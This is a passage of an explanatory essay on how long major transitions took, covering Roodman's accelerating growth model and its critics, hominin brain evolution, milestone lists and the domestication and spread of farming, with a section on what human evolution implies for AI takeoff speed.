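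Roodman added chance to the curve. The growth rate is roughly s·y^B, plus a constant for slow losses or gains, plus a random shock at every moment. A plague or a lucky invention can therefore put history centuries ahead or behind. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the median path reaches infinity in 1527, but one of the 20 paths Roodman plots gets there by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

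The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman calls infinite output an explosion, a much stronger condition than explosive growth, which usually means world output rising by more than 30% a year. If the model is correct, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure mostly reflects how few other outcomes the equation allows.

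Roodman doesn't take the prediction of infinite output literally. Real inventions take time to spread, which is enough to keep output finite, and the model leaves out limits on natural resources. In a version where growth uses up those resources, the explosion turns into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

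Roodman tested how much the projected year depends on errors in the early figures by adjusting them all by a factor that grows with their uncertainty, up to about 2.7 for the oldest, once multiplying by it and once dividing. The projected year moved only between 2043 and 2050. However, each test shifts every early figure in the same direction, so it does not show what happens if one important date is wrong and its neighbours are right.

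Recent data make more difference. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median predicted date of the explosion was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. With De Long's figures, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

The model also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives a range of possible values for world output in 1820, and the actual figure was higher than 95% of them. The same test puts output in 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile. One high result could be chance, but three in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, actual output has always been at low percentiles. A smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the world economy had averaged 3.7% since 2000.

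### How long a transition takes on a curve

With B = 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time at that rate | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 18,200 years |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 1,820 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 182 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 18 years |
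| 100% | 8 months | 22 months |

Every tenfold rise in the growth rate uses up 90% of the time remaining before the singularity. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 1,640 years, from 1% to 10% about 164 years, and from 10% to 100% about 16 years. Going from 3.5%, roughly today's rate, to 30%, which counts as explosive growth, would take about 46 years.

So in this model, how long the change to industry took depends entirely on which two growth rates someone chooses as its start and end. It took sixteen centuries if measured from 0.1% to 1%, but 91 years if measured from 1% to 2%.

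Dividing this curve into tenfold steps would give successive transitions of sixteen centuries, sixteen decades and sixteen years. These durations resemble Hanson's few millennia, few centuries and few years, even though the curve only accelerates steadily. The shortening of Hanson's transitions is therefore not evidence that they were separate events.

### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* makes the fullest case against the curve. The discussion below it, which includes Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is as useful as the essay.

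Garfinkel mainly objects to the early data. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book, and even taken at face value, they show little acceleration. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the population figures up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth (B = 0). Giving more weight to the longer intervals produced a B above zero, but mostly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, evidence for acceleration appeared only around the Industrial Revolution.

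If a world had no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, fitting the equation to its whole history would give a clearly positive B, even though the growth rate jumped once and was otherwise constant. A positive B for the whole of history therefore shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value of B. Garfinkel spent much of his essay testing whether B is 1, as Kremer found, but any B above zero sends the curve to infinity in a finite time. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman's complaint about unmeasured fits also applied to Garfinkel, because any curve fits if the error term is loose enough. Garfinkel replied that with data this bad, he would give little weight to any result that depended on how the errors were modelled.

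Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, and looked at longer spans instead. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates show a rise from four million people to under 200 million, which is less than fiftyfold, so growth must have sped up at some point. But he conceded that the argument is fragile. If the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period. That is not far from the usual figures, so an error of that size at one date would remove most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

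The smooth curve predicts too much growth between 1 and 1700 CE. With Roodman's B and an infinity in 2047, output should have grown about 25-fold over that period. Christiano's estimate is that population grew roughly fivefold, and income per person rose only a little. Roodman's random shocks can account for the gap, since the period includes the fall of Rome and the Black Death. But the model then relies heavily on chance, because seventeen centuries of slow growth have to be bad luck and the faster growth of the nineteenth century has to be good luck.

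Garfinkel prefers what he calls a phase transition, in which something that had held growth back gave way and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast. Most economic historians he had read tell some version of this story. It is consistent with the Industrial Revolution beginning in Britain, when China was about as advanced and had around 30 times as many people. If larger populations produced more invention, China would have been the more likely place for it to begin. The explanation also fits the large differences in growth between modern countries. South Korea has at times grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, which the size of their populations does not explain.

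Christiano answers that delays of 500 years are normal in a model with this much randomness. If China would have industrialised a few centuries after Britain, its delay is consistent with the curve. Garfinkel doubts that China would have done so. Its population surged in the eighteenth century, but he attributes this largely to American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grow on land too poor for rice, and he finds few signs of faster invention.

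They also disagreed about which idea to favor by default. Christiano pointed out that three exponentials need more parameters than one curve and still fit the data after 1500 badly. He added that the longer the list of things that changed around 1800, the less the change looks like a jump, unless someone can explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel replied that a phase transition need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that he would be more surprised by one equation covering foraging, farming and industrial societies than by a messy story.

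The economic historian Anton Howes suggested that the whole curve is made of small jumps, a view that fits neither side. Each invention gives a large gain to its first users and less to later ones, until everyone who can use it has it, as happened with the tractor. Growth looks exponential when many of these limited gains come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. On this view, whether a few of the jumps count as revolutions depends on how closely one looks at the curve.

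The dispute matters less for forecasting than its length suggests. Roodman was willing to accept that growth speeds up in episodes, and noted that Hanson's episodes imply much the same future, since each new mode would arrive sooner and grow faster than the last. Karnofsky left both readings open. Garfinkel put the odds of at least one more jump above one half if the only evidence is that two have already happened. The dispute does affect how specific a forecast can be, because the curve gives a date while two past jumps give only a rough chance of another.

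### Growth that adds instead of multiplying

A more recent argument challenges both the curve and the exponential modes. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. In this view, new ideas add to old ones instead of multiplying them. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year, but after 50 years it has reached 200 and the same 2 points are only 1%.

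Over several centuries, though, the yearly gain has changed. Philippon finds that it stepped up near 1650, 1830 and 1930, and he returned to the additive view in 2026 with the economists Jones and López-Salido. If those breaks are right, the Industrial Revolution was at least two changes in the growth rate, 180 years apart, and another as large as these came a century later, after Shalizi's singularity was supposed to have ended.

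The additive view also fits the recent slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with Roodman's and Hanson's models. Percentage growth should drift down between breaks, so a slowdown is expected almost a century after the last one. But the view explains little about the thousands of years before 1650, and it covers only productivity. Total output can still accelerate if population and capital grow fast enough, so additive productivity growth does not by itself rule out Roodman's curve for the whole economy.

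### What would tell a jump from a curve

The three views differ most in what they predict for the long stretches between revolutions. If history went in jumps, the growth rate should have been flat on average from the spread of farming until shortly before industry. If history followed one accelerating curve, the rate should have risen throughout that period. On the additive view, it should have fallen slowly after each step.

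The data from before 1500 are not good enough to show whether growth followed one accelerating curve or a series of jumps. Comparing growth in the few thousand years before 1 CE with growth in the 1,500 years after it would help, but the result depends on how many people were alive in 1 CE. Roodman uses a published margin of error of plus or minus 75% for that date, and an error of a factor of 1.5 is enough to change the answer. Even accurate figures for the years before about 5000 BCE would not help, because Hanson's model also has slow growth then, with foraging still dominant. Separate records from regions that had no contact with each other would be better than one world total. A sudden rise followed by a level stretch in each region would favour jumps. Some radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel cites show this pattern, with a sharp rise in population and then little growth or a decline,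 but Christiano doubts that the method can track population at all when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

The figures after 1500 are better, and they are evidence against the simplest form of each model. The growth rate rose over several centuries, which looks more like a curve than a sudden switch. But it rose faster in the nineteenth century than Roodman's curve allows, and it has not risen in the past half century, when it should have more than doubled according to the curve.

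Data from the next few decades may not settle whether Roodman's or Hanson's model is right either. If AI or anything else pushed world growth to 10% a year, growth would be back near Roodman's curve, but it could also be entering Hanson's next mode. Telling the two apart would require waiting to see whether growth kept rising, as on Roodman's curve, or settled at a new rate, as in Hanson's modes.

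## Fossils, artefacts and lists of milestones from before farming

The growth models have almost no data from before 10,000 BCE. The direct evidence for earlier periods is skulls and artefacts. These show changes in bodies and behaviour, so any duration estimated from them is how long those changes took, rather than how long the growth rate took to change.

### How fast brains grew

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives, going back to the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. The space inside a fossil skull shows roughly how big the brain was. The average volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

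| Species | Approximate dates | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (one skull) | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml |
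| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, late ice age | before about 10,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 ml |

A living person's brain is about 3.3 times as large as the average chimpanzee's, which is 405 ml. Most of the growth came in the last two million years.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls covering 3.2 million years. In a steady exponential fitted to all the skulls, brain size doubles about every 1.7 million years. But when Gingerich grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals, growth came in two bursts. Brains stayed much the same size until about 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, stopped growing until 700,000, and grew again until about 10,000 years ago.

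That pattern depends on the size of the intervals. With 200,000-year intervals, the two pauses look like random drift. With no grouping, brain size seems mostly unchanged. Gingerich chose 100,000 years because the fossil dates are about that precise. The turning points stay in roughly the same places under most choices, but their dates are uncertain. The first burst could have begun at any time between 2.3 and 1.7 million years ago.

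Gingerich also estimated that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, the same as the median in field studies of living species. Over the past 3.2 million years, brain size has increased by about 13 standard deviations. If it had increased by the typical amount every generation, this would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. Brains could have grown about a thousand times faster than they did, but most of the changes cancelled out.

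Researchers disagree about whether brains grew in steps. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with jumps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago, the earlier one an increase of 80%. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases arrived with new species, and that the brains of *Homo ergaster* and its African relatives did not grow for some 800,000 years. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found instead that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the more recent ones. They ran each model 1,000 times with different family trees, dates and body weights.

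The disagreement is partly about which skulls belong to the same species. If researchers have lumped two species together, and a larger-brained one replaced a smaller-brained one, the change will look like growth within a single species. Tattersall and colleagues believe this has happened often. In Java, for example, skulls get larger over a million years, but the trend weakens if the latest and largest ones belong to a separate species. Püschel and colleagues tried other classifications and got the same result, though they could not test for species that nobody has recognised.

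Even the quicker reading gives bursts of half a million years or more, and brain volume may not be the right thing to time. Small-brained australopiths were making stone tools by about 2.8 million years ago, and their brains did not grow afterwards. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml (*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*). Human power has grown most since the ice age, yet our brains have shrunk by about 11% over that time.

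### When people began to behave like us

Art, ornaments and varied tools are closer to what people mean by the rise of humans. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that fully modern behaviour appeared about 50,000 years ago, when a genetic change affected the brain and probably made modern language possible. He looked for a change that would leave no trace in bone because people with nearly modern skeletons had already lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years. From around 50,000 years ago, archaeologists find ornaments, carefully shaped tools of bone and ivory, and, in Europe, carved figures and painted caves. Klein also relied on ostrich-eggshell beads at least 40,000 years old from Enkapune Ya Muto, a rock shelter in Kenya.

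Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this kind of account in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), arguing that the change looks sudden in Europe because modern humans arrived there from Africa with their habits already formed. In Africa, the same habits appear one at a time, in places far apart. Blades, stone points and ground pigment go back more than 200,000 years, and barbed bone points from Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, are about 90,000 years old. Later finds support their argument. Blombos Cave in South Africa has yielded engraved pigment and shell beads about 75,000 years old, and Bizmoune Cave in Morocco has yielded beads about 150,000 years old.

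Evidence from Neanderthals also counts against a late genetic change. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* describes pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with Neanderthals, and reports that a gene variant once linked to modern behaviour also appears in their DNA. Fossils from Spain suggest that the Neanderthal line existed by about 450,000 years ago. If Neanderthals used symbols, the capacity to do so either is more than 450,000 years old or evolved twice, and neither fits a single mutation 50,000 years ago.

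*The revolution that still isn't* (Scerri and Will, 2023) re-examines the African evidence and rejects both the idea that innovations arrived suddenly as a package and the later idea that they accumulated smoothly. Innovations appear in one region and not in another, last for a while, and often vanish, and there are long periods with little change. Scerri and Will attribute this pattern mainly to population size and how well populations were connected, with no matching change in the brain. The idea of a sudden change survives in popular books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Harari, though Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will* calls it "almost certainly wrong".

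Tattersall and colleagues still defend a short event, but place it earlier. They argue that the anatomy of *Homo sapiens* was in place by about 230,000 years ago, and that symbolic thought began around 100,000 years ago, when people whose brains could already handle language invented it. They compare this to birds, which had feathers long before they flew. They think the invention was quick because they see no time in the record for a slow one, an argument that relies on the absence of earlier symbols.

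A lack of symbolic artefacts is weak evidence that people did not think symbolically. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined the belongings of three groups of present-day African foragers. Nobody doubts that these people think symbolically, yet most of what they make would rot, and what survived would mainly be tools for preparing food and materials. Their belongings suggest that people could easily make art only in things like sand and skin and never in bone or stone, which the archaeologist Steven Mithen had thought unlikely.

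Gaps in the record can also make a slow change look sudden. Suppose a craft leaves, on average, one trace every 20,000 years that archaeologists will later find. The oldest known example will then be about 20,000 years younger than the craft. If the population grows tenfold, traces become ten times as common, and the average delay falls to 2,000 years. Many crafts invented at different times over the previous 20,000 years would then appear in the record almost together, which would look like a revolution in thinking even though only the population had changed. Dating errors can make a quick change look slow by spreading its traces over thousands of years.

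The length of this transition depends on what counts as the change. Brain growth took about two million years, including a pause of 800,000 years. The slow assembly of modern behaviour took 200,000 years or more. Klein's mutation, or the invention of language as Tattersall and colleagues describe it, would have been too quick for archaeologists to measure. The African finds support a slow change in behaviour, but they can't rule out a quick change in ability that took a long time to show up in durable objects.

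No one can measure the transition by growth either, because Hanson's population estimates for foragers are hundreds of thousands of years apart. A tenfold change in the growth rate between two of them would be undetectable.

### What human evolution implies about AI

AI forecasters care about this case because a modest change in brains seems to have produced an enormous increase in power. If intelligence works that way, AI systems might also go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a short time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', yet no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work.

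He attributed most of the difference to better design. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much sooner. Gingerich's estimate of change per generation supports this step, since at that rate the whole increase in brain size could have happened in a couple of thousand years.

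Yudkowsky next made an economic argument about brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, evolution could have kept the same amount of thought and shrunk the brain to save energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky also saw no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last, and concluded that a mind able to redesign itself should find large gains too.

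By the same reasoning, the recent shrinkage of the brain counts against Yudkowsky's argument. He accepted that it might mean the returns on thinking, or on brain size, have levelled off. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that symbolic thought needs less brain tissue than the older kind of thought, so large brains became a waste of energy. If so, more efficient thought eventually did lead to smaller brains, though not necessarily to less intelligent people.

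Paul Christiano accepts that humans became powerful abruptly but doubts that AI will follow the same pattern. Richard Ngo quotes his argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. In Christiano's view, evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build on what others know, so a few simple changes might have made them far better at all three. Accumulated knowledge mostly benefits the group and its descendants, while selection acts mainly on individuals. An ability that isn't being selected for can jump when it happens to improve. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

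Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if many abilities arrived together, a small change in design must be able to produce them all. AI researchers could come across such a change, whatever they were aiming for.

Ngo thinks Christiano's argument depends on two claims. The first, which he gives a 50% chance, is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture. The second, which he gives 30%, is that people are good at finding every simple change that would greatly improve AI. On the first, he cites work by Lewis and Laland on copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through ten people on average before it is lost. At 95% it passes through twenty, and at 99% a hundred. Culture may therefore have suddenly gone from nearly useless to valuable when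 animals became slightly better at copying. In that case, the jump came from how culture works, and evolution hadn't missed any simple changes.

On the second point, Ngo notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them, so people can miss big improvements too. Researchers also leave the detailed design of modern systems to a training process, which may reward something slightly different from what they want, much as evolution did.

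Yudkowsky considered whether language was a one-time gain. If humans beat chimpanzees mainly because they can store and share knowledge, a smarter machine cannot cross that threshold again. He replied that humans may have only just crossed it, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. The writer Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives the one-time gain more weight. He argues that human abilities took off when people began to pass on what they had learned in their lifetimes, and that AI developers already pass such gains from one system to the next. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* questions how anyone can know that this caused the human take-off. Modern humans are unusually good at learning from each other, but this may be a result of the take-off as much as its cause. Similarly, a chihuahua is much less dangerous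 than a wolf, but harmlessness isn't what first set the ancestors of dogs apart.

*Homo sapiens* had existed for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time our ancestors were thinly spread foragers. A better brain was evidently not enough to transform the world quickly, which favours explanations in which accumulated knowledge played a large part. Yudkowsky can reply that 200,000 years is very short for evolution, and that the brain still had to come first. We can't tell from the fossils whether the brain or accumulated knowledge mattered more, because there has only been one such take-off.

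Christiano's argument is about whether usefulness rises smoothly, so progress in AI could still be fast even if he is right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the same premise, that evolution never optimised brains for science, but is optimistic about speed because developers can train AI specifically for research, so it could become much better at it than people are.

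### Milestones with shrinking gaps

Some writers list the most important events in the history of life or the universe and measure the gaps between them, instead of using bones or growth rates. The physicist Theodore Modis combined lists from sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, counting an event that appeared on several lists as a single milestone. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used these milestones to plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales rising in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from the origin of the Galaxy to the twentieth century.

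The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list, from the first life on Earth to the information revolution, and found that each interval was about 2.67 times shorter than the last. If that continues, infinitely many intervals fit into a finite time. Call the last completed interval L. The ones still to come add up to

L/2.67 + L/2.67² + L/2.67³ + … = L/(2.67 − 1) = L/1.67

For example, if the last two milestones were in 1850 and 1950, the next gaps are 37, 14, 5 and 2 years. These and all later gaps add up to 60 years, so the series ends in 2010. This date is sensitive to the choice of events and the ratio. Moving the earlier milestone from 1850 to 1800 makes the last interval 150 years and delays the end to 2040. Keeping 1850 but using a ratio of 2 delays it to 2050.

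Panov's own date was about 2004. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, the social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted a curve in which the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. This is hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's population curve. His curve put the singularity in 2029 when fitted to the list by Modis and Kurzweil, and in 2027 when fitted to Panov's. Korotayev expects the acceleration to end around then and the pace of change to slow. Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to much the same milestones and concluded that change had been fastest around 1990. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from trends in computing, not from the chart.

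The same data therefore support a singularity, a slowdown still to come and a slowdown that has already begun. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, extended the law backwards and found that the chemistry leading to life must have taken 5 to 7 billion years, which is longer than the roughly 4.5 billion years the Earth has existed. Panov took this as a sign that life began elsewhere in the Galaxy, but it could equally mean that the law doesn't hold that far back.

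The main objection is that people list more events from recent times than from the distant past. Someone writing today may count the steam engine and the computer as separate milestones but count a million years of stone tools as one. For example, LePoire (2019), in *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates*, places six transitions at about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago, each about a third as long ago as the one before. Any series with this pattern must converge on the moment of writing, so someone who chose events in the same proportions in 1500 would have dated the singularity to 1500.

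The straight line on Kurzweil's chart also comes partly from how the chart is constructed. An event 1,000 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 1,000 years, so recent events always have short gaps. The line is straighter than this limit requires, but a tendency to choose events with gaps proportional to their age would make it that straight.

Defenders reply that different people, working independently, found the same pattern. Kurzweil used 15 lists, and Korotayev stresses that Panov didn't know of Kurzweil's work. This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but the compilers still share a bias because they all looked back from about the same date. Lists from other centuries would be a better test. A list made in 1800 should point to roughly the same singularity as one made in 2000 if the acceleration is real, but to a date near 1800 if it comes from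 hindsight.

Milestone lists can still be useful for timing a single transition, because the events being compared are of similar age. LePoire listed the steps towards farming, weighted them equally, and found that going from 10% to 90% of them took about 9,000 years, much longer than the 2,400 to 5,500 years derived from Hanson's growth curves. But equal weighting is a strong assumption when one step is settling in villages and another is making metal tools, and adding a few early or late events would change the estimated length.

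## The archaeology of the change to farming

Archaeologists can date crops directly, so they don't need a weighted list of milestones to time the change to farming. The length of the change still varies a lot with how it is measured. In southwest Asia, the best-studied case, wild cereals took about 3,000 years to become domesticated. Farming took more than 3,000 years to spread from there to north-west Europe. Across the world, the change lasted over 9,000 years, since people in eastern North America began to rely mainly on crops only about 2,000 years ago. It is much harder to say how long the growth rate took to rise, and one group of researchers finds that farming did not raise the long-run rate.

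### From wild grain to crops

Wild wheat and barley sow themselves when their ripe ears shatter, and each piece that falls has a smooth scar where it broke off. In domesticated plants, mutations keep the ear whole until someone threshes it, and threshing leaves a rough scar. Archaeologists can count the two kinds of scar to estimate how much of a crop depended on farmers to plant it.

The other common sign of domestication is larger seeds. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, found that most seeds became 20–60% thicker or broader under domestication. But recent evidence from two early villages in southern Jordan suggests that seed size is a poor guide to when domestication began. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, found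 that the barley and wheat at both sites still had shattering ears between about 9400 and 8700 BCE. When people reoccupied one of the sites, el-Hemmeh, from about 7500 BCE, most of the ears no longer shattered. Yet the average breadth of the barley grains there had increased only slightly, from 2.40 mm to 2.47 mm.

Carbon isotopes in the grains, which record how much water a plant had, showed that larger grains tended to come from wetter conditions. But water accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh, and it can't explain why the barley at the other village, Sharara, had smaller grains despite growing in wetter conditions. Still, a large early grain may come from a well-watered wild plant, so dating the start of domestication to the first large grains probably makes the process seem longer than it was.

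The scars are better evidence of how long the change took. According to Fuller and colleagues, the change to non-shattering ears took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006) dates the first non-shattering wheat to about 9,500 years ago and finds that shattering forms were still common in fields 2,000 years later. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) gives about 3,000 years for the whole documented change in wheat and barley.

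Researchers once thought domestication was much faster. Field experiments with wild einkorn, emmer and barley suggested that a crop could become fully domesticated within 200 years, and perhaps in 20 or 30, without anyone deliberately selecting seed. Plants whose ears shatter drop much of their seed before a late harvest, so farmers gather and sow proportionally more seed from plants that keep theirs.

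The difference depends on how strong that advantage was. Suppose non-shattering plants leave a fraction s more offspring each year than shattering ones. Their share of the crop then rises from 10% to 90% in roughly ln 81 / s years, by the same arithmetic as for Hanson's growth modes. That rise takes 200 years if the advantage is about 2% a year, and 20 or 30 years if it is 15 to 25%. For Chinese rice, Allaby and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 0.1% before 5500 BCE and a little over 0.3% between 5000 and 4500 BCE. At 0.3% the change takes about 1,500 years, and at 0.1% about 4,400.

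So the experiments probably showed correctly how selection works, but early farmers applied it less consistently. People let fields lie fallow, harvested in different ways and added wild grain to their stores, all of which weakened selection. Isolation from wild plants may have sped up domestication. On Cyprus, einkorn grain size increased about ten times as fast as on the mainland, measured in standard deviations per generation. Rye, a much later crop, took only 500 to 1,000 years to domesticate in Europe, according to *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*.

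Some researchers doubt the slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of the proportions of shattering and non-shattering remains. If half the scars in a rubbish heap are rough, the crop may have been half domesticated, or people may have mixed a fully domesticated crop with wild grain. The 3,000-year sequence also combines many sites, because nobody has found one occupied throughout. But there is some evidence from single sites, such as Tianluoshan in China, where the share of domesticated-type rice rose gradually over 300 to 400 years of occupation. The change could also have taken more than 3,000 years, since Allaby and colleagues think the slow start may mean that selection began before the end of the ice age.

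### Other places where farming began

Southwest Asia was one of perhaps more than 20 places where people domesticated plants independently. The dates below come mostly from Fuller and colleagues, but the rice date comes from Allaby and colleagues.

| Region | Crops | Evidence of domestication or farming |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Mexico | Squash, then maize | Squash 10,000–8,000 years ago; maize by 8,700 |
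| Northern China | Millets | Widespread by 8,000–7,500 years ago |
| New Guinea | Bananas, taro, yams | Garden plots 7,000–6,400 years ago |
| Lower Yangtze, China | Rice | Domestication ended about 6,000–5,500 years ago |
| West Africa | Pearl millet | Mostly non-shattering by 4,000 years ago |
| Eastern North America | Several seed crops | Domesticated by 4,500–4,000 years ago |

Crops on different continents changed at similarly slow rates, so the slow pace in southwest Asia was not unique to that region. Domestication also began at very different times. West Africans were still domesticating millet thousands of years after people in southwest Asia had begun growing domesticated wheat.

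A society could grow domesticated crops long before it lived by farming. Fuller and colleagues reserve the word agriculture for the stage when growing crops became a society's main economic activity. In one Peruvian valley, people were eating several crops 2,000 years before they dug irrigation ditches. In eastern North America, more than 2,000 years passed between the first domesticated seeds and the shift from wild nuts to crops. Measuring the change up to the point when people lived by farming, rather than when they first had a domesticated crop, can therefore double its length in one place.

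### Across Europe at a kilometre a year

In 1971, Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza took radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites in Europe and compared each date with the site's distance from the Near East. Farming had advanced about 1 km a year on average. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, repeated the analysis with 735 sites and got 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that speed, farming took about 100 generations to reach north-west Europe.

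Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza thought a growing population could produce such an advance without anyone planning to migrate. If families at the edge of the farmed area have many children, and the children settle a little way off, the edge moves outwards at a steady speed. In the version that Pinhasi and colleagues use, the speed is

v = √(a·m/T) / (1 + a·T/2)

Here a is the growth rate of the farming population at the frontier, m is the average squared distance people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation. The denominator allows for children staying with their parents until they grow up. With a = 3.2% a year, m = 1,500 square kilometres and T = 32 years, the formula gives a speed of about 0.8 km a year. The full range of plausible values gives 0.6 to 1.1 km a year.

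Farming spread at a steady rate on average, but with long stops. Farmers crossed the plains of central Europe in a few centuries, reaching the Paris Basin by about 7,100 years ago. The spread then paused for about 1,000 years before farming reached Britain, Ireland and northern Europe.

The speed fits migration, but it doesn't rule out that foragers learned farming from their neighbours. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated both processes and found that realistic rates of learning hardly changed the speed. Ancient DNA is much more informative, because if farming had spread by learning, Europe would have ended up with far more forager ancestry. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* traces Europe's early farmers to migrants from the Aegean and western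 Anatolia who began arriving about 8,600 years ago. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* estimates that mixed Neolithic populations had about 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry.

LaPolice and colleagues fitted their simulation to the DNA of 618 Neolithic Europeans. They conclude that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any year, and that nearly everyone had children within their own group. The effect of even modest learning would have accumulated as the frontier moved. In a simpler version of their model, a learning rate of 0.1 per generation reduced farmer ancestry to less than half.

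The 3,000 years therefore mostly measure how long one population took to grow and spread across a continent. They are weak evidence of how quickly people can adopt a better way of producing food when they want to. Foragers could become farmers, as those in Anatolia did, but such conversions contributed little to the spread of farming through Europe.

### Whether farming made populations grow faster

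A population with many births leaves a cemetery with many young skeletons. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that the share of young people in European cemeteries rose after farming arrived, which indicates a rise in fertility that researchers call the Neolithic demographic transition. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) confirmed the pattern in a larger set of cemeteries. By one estimate, fertility rose by about two births per woman. But the skeletons don't show how much deaths rose, and the growth rate depends on the difference between births and deaths.

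Radiocarbon dates give a second kind of evidence. More people leave more hearths, bones and charred seeds, so the number of dated finds from each century should roughly follow the population. Researchers add up the probability distributions of all the dates in a region and correct for older material being more likely to have rotted or washed away. This gives an estimate of relative population over time, with some false peaks where the radiocarbon calibration curve is irregular.

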